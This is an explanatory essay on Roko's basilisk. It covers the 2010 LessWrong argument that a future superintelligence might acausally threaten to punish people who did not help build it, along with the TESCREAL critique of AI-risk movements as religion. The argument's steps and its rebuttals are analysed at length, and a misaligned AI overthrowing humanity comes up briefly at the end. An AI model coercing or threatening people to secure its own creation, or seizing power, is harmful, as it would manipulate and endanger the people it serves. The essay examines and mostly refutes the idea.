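# Roko's Basilisk in the TESCREAL Critique of AI-Risk Thought

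## What was Roko's basilisk, and what happened on LessWrong in 2010?

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a user called Roko posted on the web forum LessWrong in July 2010. According to the argument, a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might have reason to punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. By this reasoning, reading the post puts the reader at risk, so the argument was later named after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. Critics of movements concerned with AI risk now often cite the episode as a sign that those movements resemble a religion or a cult.

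Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss how to reason well. He also worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worried that a machine far more intelligent than any human could destroy humanity unless its builders gave it the right goals. In 2010, most regular users of the forum knew two of his ideas. One, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was a proposal that such a machine should aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought things through. The other, timeless decision theory (TDT), was an account of rational choice, which Roko used to attack CEV.

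### Roko's argument

The post was a sequel to *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), a complaint about incentives that Roko had published a day earlier, on 22 July. Roko wrote that people who give heavily to unusual causes take time and money from the few people close to them and spread the benefit over billions of strangers. Friends, family and partners notice and punish the giver, Roko argued, while the strangers never notice the benefit. Roko added that believing in a grave danger which only a select group understands "makes you feel like you are in a cult".

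"Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" followed on 23 July. In it Roko raised an "ominous possibility". Suppose all goes well and a single benevolent AI comes to run the world. That AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. With the assumptions that Roko borrowed from the forum spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

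1. Humans will one day build a superintelligence, and in the favourable case it will pursue CEV.
2. It will want to have existed sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, and an AI that could have saved them will count each day of delay as a loss.
3. It will be able to punish people who could have helped and did not. If they have died, it can make accurate copies of them and punish the copies.
4. A copy's suffering counts as the original person's own.
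5. People who foresee the punishment can be moved by it to give more now, so a policy of punishing brings the AI's creation forward.

If all five hold, the AI has a reason to adopt the policy and aim it at people who have thought about the matter, since only they can respond to the incentive.

The premise about copies sounds the oddest to outsiders, though the argument doesn't need it if the AI arrives within the donor's lifetime. The premise rests on the view that a person is a pattern of information, and that no running instance of the pattern has a better claim than another to be the original. The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki hostile to LessWrong, traces this view to the Extropians mailing list of the 1990s, where Yudkowsky was a regular. Someone who rejects the view has no selfish reason to fear what happens to a copy after their own death.

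An ordinary threat works because the victim hears it before deciding what to do. The AI in Roko's scenario does not yet exist when the donor decides, so the donor has to predict its behaviour and respond to the prediction. LessWrong users call this an acausal threat, because no message or other causal influence passes from the threatener to the victim.

TDT made such a threat look possible. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, an agent should pick the act with the best effects. Under TDT, in a one-line definition that IFLScience quotes, agents should choose as though they were determining the result of "the abstract computation that they implement". The two theories can differ in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player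 gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice because the same computation produces it, even though neither player's choice causes the other's. The only possible outcomes are then $10 each or $1 each, so TDT recommends cooperating.

This reasoning does not require the two players to live at the same time. Roko saw that the link that lets distant agents cooperate might also let one of them extort the other. Suppose an early agent knows a later agent's full program, which includes an instruction to hurt anyone who did not pay. A later agent running causal decision theory would never carry out the instruction, since hurting people cannot change what they paid. The early agent could see this in the program and keep the money. A later agent running TDT might carry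 it out, so the early agent would seem to have a reason to pay. Stuart Armstrong had already discussed acausal blackmail as a consequence of TDT in a LessWrong post of March 2010.

Retellings usually present the argument as a reason to build the AI. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, describes a benevolent AI that could coerce people into "doing the right thing", namely building it. Roko's conclusion was nearly the reverse. As Rob Bensinger explained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Roko claimed that if people build an AI that pursues CEV, it will torture the less generous donors. Someone who accepts that claim can take it as a reason not to build such an AI. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to SIAI's gates rather than extra money, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Roko wanted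 SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that could not use negative incentives against people working on existential risk.

Bensinger's account is right about the design objection, but the post also offered donors a way to protect themselves. It said they should buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving any winnings to AI research. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length on the forum, some version of the buyer wins in some branch of reality and so meets the obligation to donate. According to RationalWiki, a commenter asked whether Roko was really doing this, and Roko answered "sure". Roko therefore opposed the AI design that would create the threat while treating the threat as real enough to plan around.

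### Why the threat fails

Most commenters on LessWrong rejected the argument at the time, mainly because they thought the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates where the argument fails.

Let punishment cost the AI an amount c in resources, say 1 unit. Once the AI exists, people have already given whatever they gave. Punishing them changes none of it, so the result of punishing is −c, a loss of 1 unit. To get round this, Roko has to assess the policy as a whole, as it would look before anyone decides whether to help. Let B be the gain from earlier help, and let p be the chance that people both predict the policy in detail and give in to it. The policy pays only if

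p × B > c.

If B is 1,000 units, p has to exceed one in a thousand for the policy to produce a net gain. If p is one in a million, the policy brings in 0.001 units on average and uses 1, for a net loss of 0.999.

Newcomb's problem, the kind of case TDT was meant to handle, gives good reason to put p close to zero. In it, a near-perfect predictor offers a player two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only the closed box, and otherwise nothing. TDT recommends taking only the closed box, because the prediction tracks the choice. In the basilisk story, the AI is the player and a human being in 2010 is the predictor. The AI gives something up so that the human's earlier prediction will favour it. But Newcomb's problem stipulates a predictor who is almost never wrong, whereas no reader of a web forum can work out how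 one particular superintelligence would behave from a program that nobody has written. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2014, saying that as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim of this kind of blackmail even by trying.

Fear alone does not raise p. Someone who reads the post, panics and donates has not predicted what the AI will do, and would have donated whatever it later did. The AI can therefore keep the benefit of the donation without using resources to punish anyone. As Yudkowsky noted, a blackmailer in this position would most like its victims to believe the threat while it uses no resources to carry it out.

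A believer can answer that B might be enormous. RationalWiki records that someone in the original thread answered a sceptic by claiming that 10^50 lives were at stake, enough to outweigh a probability of one in a billion. This works in the formula, because 10^50 multiplied by a billionth is still far larger than any plausible c. A tiny p therefore does not fully answer people who are willing to multiply very small probabilities by very large stakes.

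But the answer depends on the threat helping the AI's cause. Threats of torture could instead turn people against the whole project, as the exchange about pitchforks suggests, in which case B is negative. Yudkowsky also pointed out in the thread that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI, and the donor would then not know which AI to appease.

Refusal is a stronger objection to the argument than either point. A person who ignores all such threats as a matter of policy makes p zero in their own case, so p times B is zero however large B is. An AI able to predict people well enough to blackmail them would also predict the refusal and see that punishing them would achieve nothing. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people make mutually beneficial acausal trades and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He admitted in the same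 comment that he could not yet prove it formally. TDT was unfinished, and his long paper on the theory left the formal statement of the algorithm for later. The case against the basilisk in 2010 was therefore strong but informal. If a finished TDT had recommended giving in to blackmail, that would have been a reason to reject TDT rather than to give in.

### From the deleted post to the *Slate* article

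Little of this reasoning reached the public because of how Yudkowsky responded. His comment told Roko, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", and then "YOU DO NOT THINK IN SUFFICIENT DETAIL ABOUT SUPERINTELLIGENCES" that are considering whether to blackmail you. He wrote that only such thinking could give them a motive to follow through. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people "horrible nightmares", which Roko had reported in one person at SIAI, and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to act on the threat. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this kind of thinking knew the necessary detail, and was not sure that he knew it himself. He also wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought". An outsider could easily conclude that he believed Roko, but Yudkowsky later said that he had not, and that he was guarding against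 some unknown variant that might work.

According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it within four hours. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped it was. He told users to stop discussing the subject. Roko left the site and deleted the rest of their own posts and comments.

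Moderators enforced the ban without telling the people whose comments they deleted. Users discovered this in December 2010, in an unrelated thread called *Best career models for doing research?*, when they found that comments touching on Roko's post had vanished. One user had assumed that others were ignoring a comment, which had included a request for a warning if it crossed the line. "Even the people being censored don't know it," another wrote. The same week, a protester threatened to raise existential risk very slightly each time the moderators censored a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking harmful regulation. Roko came back briefly that month, wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas", and put the chance of harm at something like 1 in 500. The deletions were counterproductive for anyone who shared the worry, because they removed most of the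 objections to the argument.

For some months, users called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". The present name comes from a comment on the original thread, in which a user compared Roko's idea to the images in "BLIT", a 1988 short story by the British science fiction writer David Langford. In the story, the images have the codeword "basilisk" and crash the mind of anyone who looks at them, and a terrorist stencils one on walls. Another user wrote "Roko's basilisk" in February 2011, and the name remained in use.

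With discussion closed on LessWrong, RationalWiki became the main public source on the basilisk for several years. Its editors described the argument as a way to persuade people to support or fund AI work, and Bensinger complained that they never cited anyone who had used it that way. The story reached a general audience on 17 July 2014, when David Auerbach published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in *Slate*. Auerbach wrote that the basilisk endangered only people who had already accepted its premises, and described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by it. That November, the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it in a caption. Other outlets repeated the version in which Roko tells everyone to help the machines or suffer.

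LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and put up a wiki page with its own account of the affair. Bensinger announced the page and wrote that the long ban had been a "(demonstrably) ineffective way" to teach people to be careful with information hazards, meaning information that can harm people if it is known or spread.

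## What do Torres and Gebru argue, and do they cite the basilisk?

In 2023, eight years after LessWrong lifted its ban on discussing the basilisk, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL. It groups the Rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong, with six other movements or schools of thought. Torres and Gebru argue that the group amounts to a secular religion, and that its hopes help explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could match people at any intellectual task.

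Torres once belonged to the group they now criticise. They grew up evangelical, left the faith and took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026). Torres told Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (2023) that they had first criticised transhumanism in print, but came to think that its technologies were inevitable and that it was better to help steer them. They then spent years among researchers on existential risk. In a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said they left partly because of the history of utopian movements that turned violent. Many of these movements, Torres said, had combined a vision of paradise with a belief that the ends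 justify the means.

Gebru studies algorithmic bias and founded the research institute DAIR. More than ten years before the event, an acquaintance told her that even a tiny chance of a superintelligence wiping out humanity made AI the most important thing to work on, because so many future people were at stake. She found this ridiculous, but she could then ignore the people who believed it. By 2023 they were funding and founding leading AI companies, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

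### Seven movements in one bundle

Torres explained the letters in an essay of June 2023, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

- Transhumanism is the project of using technology to turn human beings into superior "posthumans", who might be immortal or far more intelligent.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which began in the late 1980s.
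- Singularitarianism holds that runaway progress in technology, perhaps driven by AI that improves itself, will help bring about utopia.
- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, looks forward to humans merging with machines and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism is LessWrong's effort to improve human reasoning.
- Effective Altruism (EA) tries to work out, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good.
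- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future, where most of the people who could ever exist would live.

Gebru and Torres present the academic version of their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper in *First Monday*. They trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century.

Torres and Gebru's case for treating the seven ideologies as one starts with the people who link them. Torres's usual example is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and later helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main EA organisation. Yudkowsky also came out of the Extropian movement. Torres compares the overlapping ideologies to suburban sprawl, in which towns run together until nobody can find the borders.

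The history supports much of this, but the June 2023 essay defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways. Early on, it is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later, it is anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Under the second definition, a person who gives to charity on EA principles and reads LessWrong counts, whatever they think about immortality or space. Evidence of shared conferences and offices can show that someone meets the second definition, but not that they hold the beliefs the first one requires.

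Transhumanism is the link to eugenics. Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. Supporters of the first tried to change a population by influencing who had children, while supporters of the second, which began with the genetic engineering of the 1970s, hoped to alter people directly. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But Huxley's opinions reveal little about those of a LessWrong user born fifty years later, so the argument also depends on Gebru and Torres's claim that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Torres cites, among other things, a passage in which Bostrom worried that less intelligent people might outbreed the more intelligent. Such examples show that prominent members have held these views, but not how common the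 views are among everyone else the acronym covers.

AGI is central to this account because it is supposed to deliver the utopia. Torres divides believers into "accelerationists", who think the danger is low and want to build AGI quickly, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who expect AGI built with present methods to kill everyone. In Torres's view, both camps want the same future, in which digital descendants of humanity live for ever and spread through space.

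The paper also makes a safety argument that would hold even if its history were wrong. Engineers can test a bridge because someone has specified the loads it must carry. AGI has no such specification, and its builders do not agree on what it is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists several rival definitions, including OpenAI's, which covers systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". If a system is meant for any task, nobody can list the conditions under which it has to be safe. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, where they can develop safety protocols. Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon. Such tests are useful, but they don't answer the paper's objection because they don't cover the uses nobody thought of. Yudkowsky also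 thinks that nobody currently knows how to make AGI safe, so he would hardly object to the paper's conclusion.

### What they mean by "religion"

Torres's June 2023 essay calls the bundle "essentially, a 'religion' for atheists." Torres writes that twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion had given people, so they invented a faith in which humans build heaven themselves. In Torres's account, this faith promises eternal life and even a kind of resurrection, since a believer who dies too soon can have a company freeze the body for later revival. AGI takes the place of God, and an AGI that turns on its makers becomes a demon. The 2024 paper makes a similar comparison. Ahmed et al. (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite it for the claim that the bundle, like Christianity, depends on a contrast between utopia and apocalypse.

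Gebru used the phrase "secular religion" at the 2023 event to make a different point, about what the beliefs do for the people who fund them. In her account, longtermism lets a billionaire feel that saving humanity from a future catastrophe matters more than giving money away now or dealing with racial discrimination in his own factory. She used the phrase again for Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer she had known for years, who had recently begun to warn of extinction. She wondered whether scientists in his position wanted to feel important. This is a guess about motive, and even if it were right, it would not tell us whether Bengio's reasons were good.

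By May 2026 Torres was describing the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists as a "clash of eschatologies", or doctrines about the end of the world. Torres told Religion News Service that these were family disputes among people who "share most everything else". They likened the singularity to the Rapture, and visions of an AI apocalypse to the last judgement. Torres also counted effective accelerationism, a newer movement for unregulated AI development, as part of the TESCREAL bundle, although it has no letter in the acronym.

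Torres's main accusation has become harsher. In a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), they argue that nearly all views in the movement lie between "pro-extinctionism", the claim that posthumans should replace our species, and "extinction neutralism", the claim that our survival hardly matters once posthumans exist. Torres was preparing an entry on TESCREAL for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia* that makes this case and links the bundle to all the leading AI companies.

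### Looking for the basilisk

Roko's argument seems to suit this comparison well. Torres's list of parallels includes a heaven, a god and a last judgement but no hell, and an AI that tortures people for giving too little would supply one. Other authors have used the argument. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, for instance, treats the thought experiment's reception as a case of "implicit religion".

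Torres's June 2023 essay, which introduces the bundle at length and calls it a religion, never mentions the basilisk. To illustrate where Rationalist reasoning can lead, Torres instead uses Yudkowsky's argument that it would be worse for an immense number of people each to get a speck in the eye (an eyelash in Torres's version) than for one person to be tortured for 50 years.

The reasoning is simple addition. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 years of torture is as bad as a trillion specks. Then specks in the eyes of two trillion people do twice as much harm as the torture. Yudkowsky's imaginary crowd is larger than the number of atoms in the universe, so the specks would still be worse even if it took far more than a trillion to equal the torture. To reject that conclusion, one has to deny that harms add up in this way, for example by holding that no number of specks is as bad as torture.

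Torres raised the same case at the Truthdig event, calling it "an example that I often bring up" because it captures an alienated, "robotic" way of thinking. Gebru replied that maximising some sort of utility ran through all the movements. Neither mentioned the basilisk, although Gebru twice called the bundle a secular religion.

The interview with Sirius in October 2023 gave Torres an even better opening to mention the basilisk. Sirius, who had edited a transhumanist magazine, recalled that meeting someone from LessWrong had felt like being approached by a cult, and asked whether Torres had come across cult behaviour, such as worship of a leader. An obvious answer would have been that Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had deleted a frightening post and banned discussion of it. Torres instead described posts "lavishing praise on Yudkowsky" and quoted a line about his having a second brain inside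 his pineal gland. They added that someone they would not name had called the Rationalist scene in the San Francisco Bay Area a "full-grown apocalypse cult". This evidence is thin, because the pineal gland line is plainly a joke in the style of Chuck Norris jokes, and nobody can check what an unnamed person meant. The deleted post would have been stronger evidence, since the ban was real and anyone could look it up.

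The basilisk is also missing from Torres's 2026 Religion News Service article, which sets out the religious parallels again. Two Truthdig essays from 2025 open with other subjects. *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* starts with the influence that beliefs about the end of the world have had on history, and *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* starts with Yudkowsky's failed forecasts, including one that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. Torres has published much more, including a newsletter and a long book on human extinction, so these examples don't prove that Torres has never cited the basilisk. The examples do show that Torres and Gebru can explain the bundle, and call it a religion, without relying on the basilisk.

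There is a good reason for Torres to prefer the torture case. Yudkowsky defended that conclusion in his own name, whereas he says he never accepted Roko's. It also uses the kind of sum that Torres considers dangerous in longtermism. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people, a number beside which the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty all but vanish. In another passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom allows only a 1% chance that 10^52 future lives are possible, and considers cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. Multiplying these together gives

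10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 expected lives,

which is more than enough to outweigh everyone alive today. The LessWrong commenter who defended Roko's argument with 10^50 lives was doing the same kind of arithmetic. But the basilisk also needs a theory of acausal threats and an AI with a motive to punish, and Torres's objection to longtermism needs neither. So a defender who shows that LessWrong rejected the basilisk has not yet answered Torres and Gebru.

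### Brennan and Lazar reply

The fullest reply comes from Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist, whose *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that the concept is useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. An outsider who doesn't know they share these assumptions will find the two men's disagreement hard to follow. But Brennan says that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

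On religion, Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". This answers part of what Torres wrote, since a search for meaning is not by itself a sign of religion. But it does not address the more specific parallels, because most humanists do not expect to live forever or to build an all-knowing being that will solve their problems.

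Brennan's argument about the thought experiments is stronger. Moral philosophers often invent repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, because extreme cases show where a principle conflicts with an intuition. The cases don't describe real choices, since nobody could put specks in the eyes of more people than there are atoms. Brennan says that philosophers in these movements mostly treat tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs as paradoxes and try to resolve them. People who work on AI risk generally expect powerful AI within decades, so they are not staking their careers on a one-in-a-billion chance. Rationalists have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument past a certain point.

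Brennan also concedes a point that helps Torres: ethics professors tend to ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom, while Rationalists and effective altruists act on some of theirs, "and there, of course, comes the danger". Nor can Brennan offer a principle for when to leave the train. Their remaining disagreement is largely about conduct. Torres fears that people who believe paradise is at stake will one day do something terrible for it, and points to earlier utopian movements. Brennan looks at what these people do now and finds mostly fundraising, career advice and lobbying. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, is the obvious counterexample, and Brennan answers that the movement condemned him universally. Brennan has the stronger case on the present record, but good behaviour so far is only limited reassurance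 about people who may face much larger temptations later.

In 2026 Brennan objected to the newer charge as well, telling Religion News Service that Yudkowsky was "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Much of this dispute depends on the view of identity behind Roko's argument. If a copy of a person is still that person, humans live on in a future of uploaded minds. Torres thinks such a future would eliminate our species. Someone can reject that view of identity, as Torres does, without supposing that the people who hold it want everybody dead.

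Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, made a broader complaint, telling the same outlet that TESCREAL "is highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit its story. Torres answered that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and often racist. They added that the concept was new and that more people were using it. All of this may be true, but none of it answers Lazar's complaint about history.

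Lazar's second point matters more, because Torres and Gebru are making a claim about causes. Torres says that the bundle explains the race to AGI, not all AI research, and accepts that profit also drives the race. There is good evidence that these ideas influenced the founding of the companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to start the company. Backers with ties to EA gave Anthropic its early money. It is harder to show that the same ideas explain why Microsoft and Google later spent billions, since both expected AI to be very profitable. When Sirius asked how many people in Silicon Valley's boardrooms held the whole set of beliefs, Torres agreed that many would not even use the word "transhumanism", but had a "strong suspicion" that they had absorbed the ideas anyway.

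## Does the basilisk show that AI-risk thought works like a religion?

Torres and Gebru make their case without the basilisk, but other critics of the same movements feature it prominently. Most of them treat it as the hell that accompanies the heaven people hope a friendly superintelligence will bring.

### Critics who cite it

The comparison is older than the word TESCREAL. The anthropologist Beth Singler made it in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in 2017 in the journal *Implicit Religion*. Singler argued that the thought experiment drew on older religious arguments, and that the expectation of a superintelligence with aims of its own was a case of implicit religion, a term for religious patterns in activities that the people involved regard as secular. It interested her that this had happened on a forum whose users looked down on religion. She did not argue that they were wrong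 about AI, and wrote in *Don't Read This Post* (2016) that the paper would "not debate the logic, or validity" of Roko's argument.

Later authors took the comparison with religion further. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from his 2024 book *Tech Agnostic*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein calls the scenario "AI hell". He also describes the basilisk as a larger and more influential "belief community" than Way of the Future, a church that a former Google engineer registered for the worship of AI. The church's founder claimed a "couple thousand people" in 2023, but Epstein gives no figure for the basilisk. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (June 2025), writes that under Roko's logic people who knew of future AI and did not do everything to bring it about "would be damned to eternal torment".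 *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, October 2025), by Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of religion and law at Yale, opens with the basilisk and argues that the beliefs of effective altruists and Rationalists are religious "by legal metrics". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a July 2026 post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, calls the basilisk the story of "a vengeful God casting you into hell, nothing more, nothing less".

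Few of these authors rely on Torres and Gebru. The journalist David Z. Morris does so most clearly, having summarised their 2024 paper a month after it appeared. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris adds that under the basilisk thesis unbelievers "will be denied entry to the coming heaven on Earth". May mentions Torres and Gebru once, on another point, and relies on Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Farrell, who was reviewing that book, mentions neither of them. Becker's book may link May and Farrell to Torres and Gebru indirectly, since a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *More Everything Forever*, describes it as essentially a critical account of TESCREAL.

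Some of these accounts get the episode wrong. May dates the post to 2014, the year of the *Slate* article, and Epstein dates it to 2011. Both describe a threat that pushes people to build the AI, without mentioning that Roko raised it as an objection to a particular design.

### How close is the likeness?

Roko's AI is a kind of judge, and an extremely powerful one. But unlike an almighty God, it is a machine that people made, and it has to weigh whether punishing anyone is a good use of its limited resources.

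The basilisk's closest match to religion is punishment after death, but it should frighten only people who accept Roko's view of copies. The West Coast Stat Views blogger doesn't accept that view, and writes that it "shouldn't be that big of a deal" if a tortured character in a simulation has your name.

In Roko's scenario, people who have never heard the argument are completely safe from punishment. May's Canopy Forum article compares this with an old question among Christian theologians, whether people who had never heard of Christianity could be saved. Since hearing Roko's argument puts people at risk, anyone who believes it and cares about others should keep quiet about it. The narrator of *Roko’s Wager* (2022), a short story in Sci Phi Journal, calls this "a kind of reverse-evangelism". Epstein therefore gets it backwards when he extends the comparison with religion to "the need to convert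 every nonbeliever on earth". A frightened donor might recruit others to speed up work on the AI, but Yudkowsky responded by deleting the post.

The duty to give resembles a tithe, although a tithe is a tenth of income and Roko's AI expects everything a donor can spare.

The basilisk has no counterpart to some central parts of religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* lists five beliefs that Edward Herbert, in the seventeenth century, thought all religions shared: there is a supreme deity, people should worship it, virtue is the most important part of religious practice, wrongdoers should repent, and reward or punishment follows in this life and the next. Herbert took Protestant Christianity as his model, so his list should suit a comparison with the Christian hell. The basilisk has the punishment and a rough equivalent of the deity. It has no place for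 worship or repentance, and the AI spares donors whether or not they are good people.

### Pascal's wager

The basilisk's nearest religious relative is an argument by Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. Pascal held that someone unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. As The Last Word on Nothing's *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?* sets out the bet, a believer who turns out to be wrong is simply dead, while an unbeliever who turns out to be wrong goes to hell. In modern terms, let p be the chance that God exists and c the finite cost of a religious life, and count salvation as infinitely good. Believing then has an expected value of

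p × ∞ − c,

which is infinite for any p above zero.

Like Pascal's wager, Roko's argument is that people should act on something they may think improbable because so much is at stake. The two arguments also share a weakness, since another god might punish the people who bet on Pascal's, just as the rival AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2010 might punish Roko's donors.

But Roko's AI will exist only if people build it, whereas nobody's bet affects whether Pascal's God exists. Suppose a hundred people could build the AI, but only if at least fifty of them help. If all hundred refuse, there is no AI and nobody suffers. If ninety help, the AI arrives and the ten who refused are in danger. Each person's reason to help therefore depends on expecting others to help, and the group could remove the danger by agreeing not to start, whereas unbelievers could not remove the danger of hell by any agreement.

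The threat also depends on its victims' willingness to respond to it, because Roko's AI loses its motive to punish people if they firmly refuse. Pascal's God, by contrast, may judge unbelievers whether or not the prospect of judgment ever influenced them.

Albert Burneko's objection to the basilisk, in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), concerns this power to refuse. He calls the thought experiment an "enticement to abandon the concept of human intention", because its premise is that an imagined future is settled and people should adjust to it. His objection is political rather than religious. Two Anthropic engineers prompted it in September 2026 by warning on Twitter that AI could kill everyone, and Burneko thinks most such insiders want the public to accept AI as inevitable. His criticism is fair to the basilisk as people usually retell it, but it fits Roko badly, since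 he sided with the mob with pitchforks, and Yudkowsky no better, since he wants governments to stop the work.

### Three meanings of "religious"

A critic who calls AI-risk thought religious may mean that its ideas are structured like religious ones, that it does for its believers what a religion does, or that its believers accept it on faith. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The basilisk supports the claim about form most strongly, because it resembles a doctrine of hell. But that resemblance isn't enough to meet some scholarly definitions of religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a definition "substantive" if it identifies religions by the kind of reality they believe in, such as spirits or an unseen order. To exclude nations and economies, one scholar limits that reality to things that are neither empirical nor the product of anything empirical, which would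 also exclude a computer.

A "functional" definition is instead based on what a set of beliefs and practices does in people's lives. The sociologist Émile Durkheim held that religion unites people into a moral community, while the theologian Paul Tillich defined it as whatever concern organises a person's values. Showing that AI-risk thought does either would require evidence about how its adherents live, and the basilisk provides little. People can know the idea well without organising anything around it. According to the New Statesman (2025), Elon Musk and the musician Grimes bonded over a joke about it. Epstein himself allows that many who imagine such scenarios may not be entirely serious.

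May's legal argument is a better attempt to show that these movements work as a religion, and it barely uses the basilisk. May applies a three-part test from *Malnak v. Yogi*, a 1979 American case about Transcendental Meditation. A judge in that case asked whether a belief system addresses ultimate questions, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as ritual or clergy. As evidence, May cites the theory that the universe is a computer simulation, a canon of shared books, and the effective altruists' pledge to give away 10% of their income. May concedes that the outward signs are the hardest part to satisfy. Much of this evidence has little to do with AI risk. People can take the pledge and give all the money to malaria charities, and they can fear AI without thinking that they live in a simulation.

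Another problem with functional definitions is that they are too broad. Scholars have used them to count nationalism, Marxism, capitalism and even celebrity fandom as religions. If AI-risk thought also qualifies under such a definition, that gives people little reason to trust or distrust it.

The accusation of faith is the most damaging of the three, and it was central to a dispute over Cade Metz's *New York Times* report of 4 August 2025, "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". Metz wrote about Lighthaven, a Rationalist venue in Berkeley, and described the Rationalists' concerns about AI as "near-religious". Eight days later the blogger Zack M. Davis challenged him in a recorded conversation, published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting* (2025). Metz defended his wording by saying that nobody knows how to get from present systems to one that could destroy humanity,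 so the argument requires "a leap of faith". Davis replied that an uncertain argument about probabilities is not a leap of faith. He cited measurements by the research group METR showing that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz answered that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

Davis was right that a forecast can be wrong without being an act of faith, and Metz had only given reasons to doubt a forecast. Neither mentioned the basilisk, which would not have helped Metz's case because Roko set out premises and other users attacked them. Some readers had nightmares, but a person can fear an argument while thinking it probably fails, as Roko did.

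### From the basilisk to AI risk in general

Even if the basilisk were religious in all three senses, it would not follow that AI-risk thought as a whole is, because the usual argument for danger has different premises. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, gave a popular version of that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A reviewer in Lawfare found the book's thesis unproven and said it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI (give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. None of these questions concerns punishment, copies of the dead or acausal threats.

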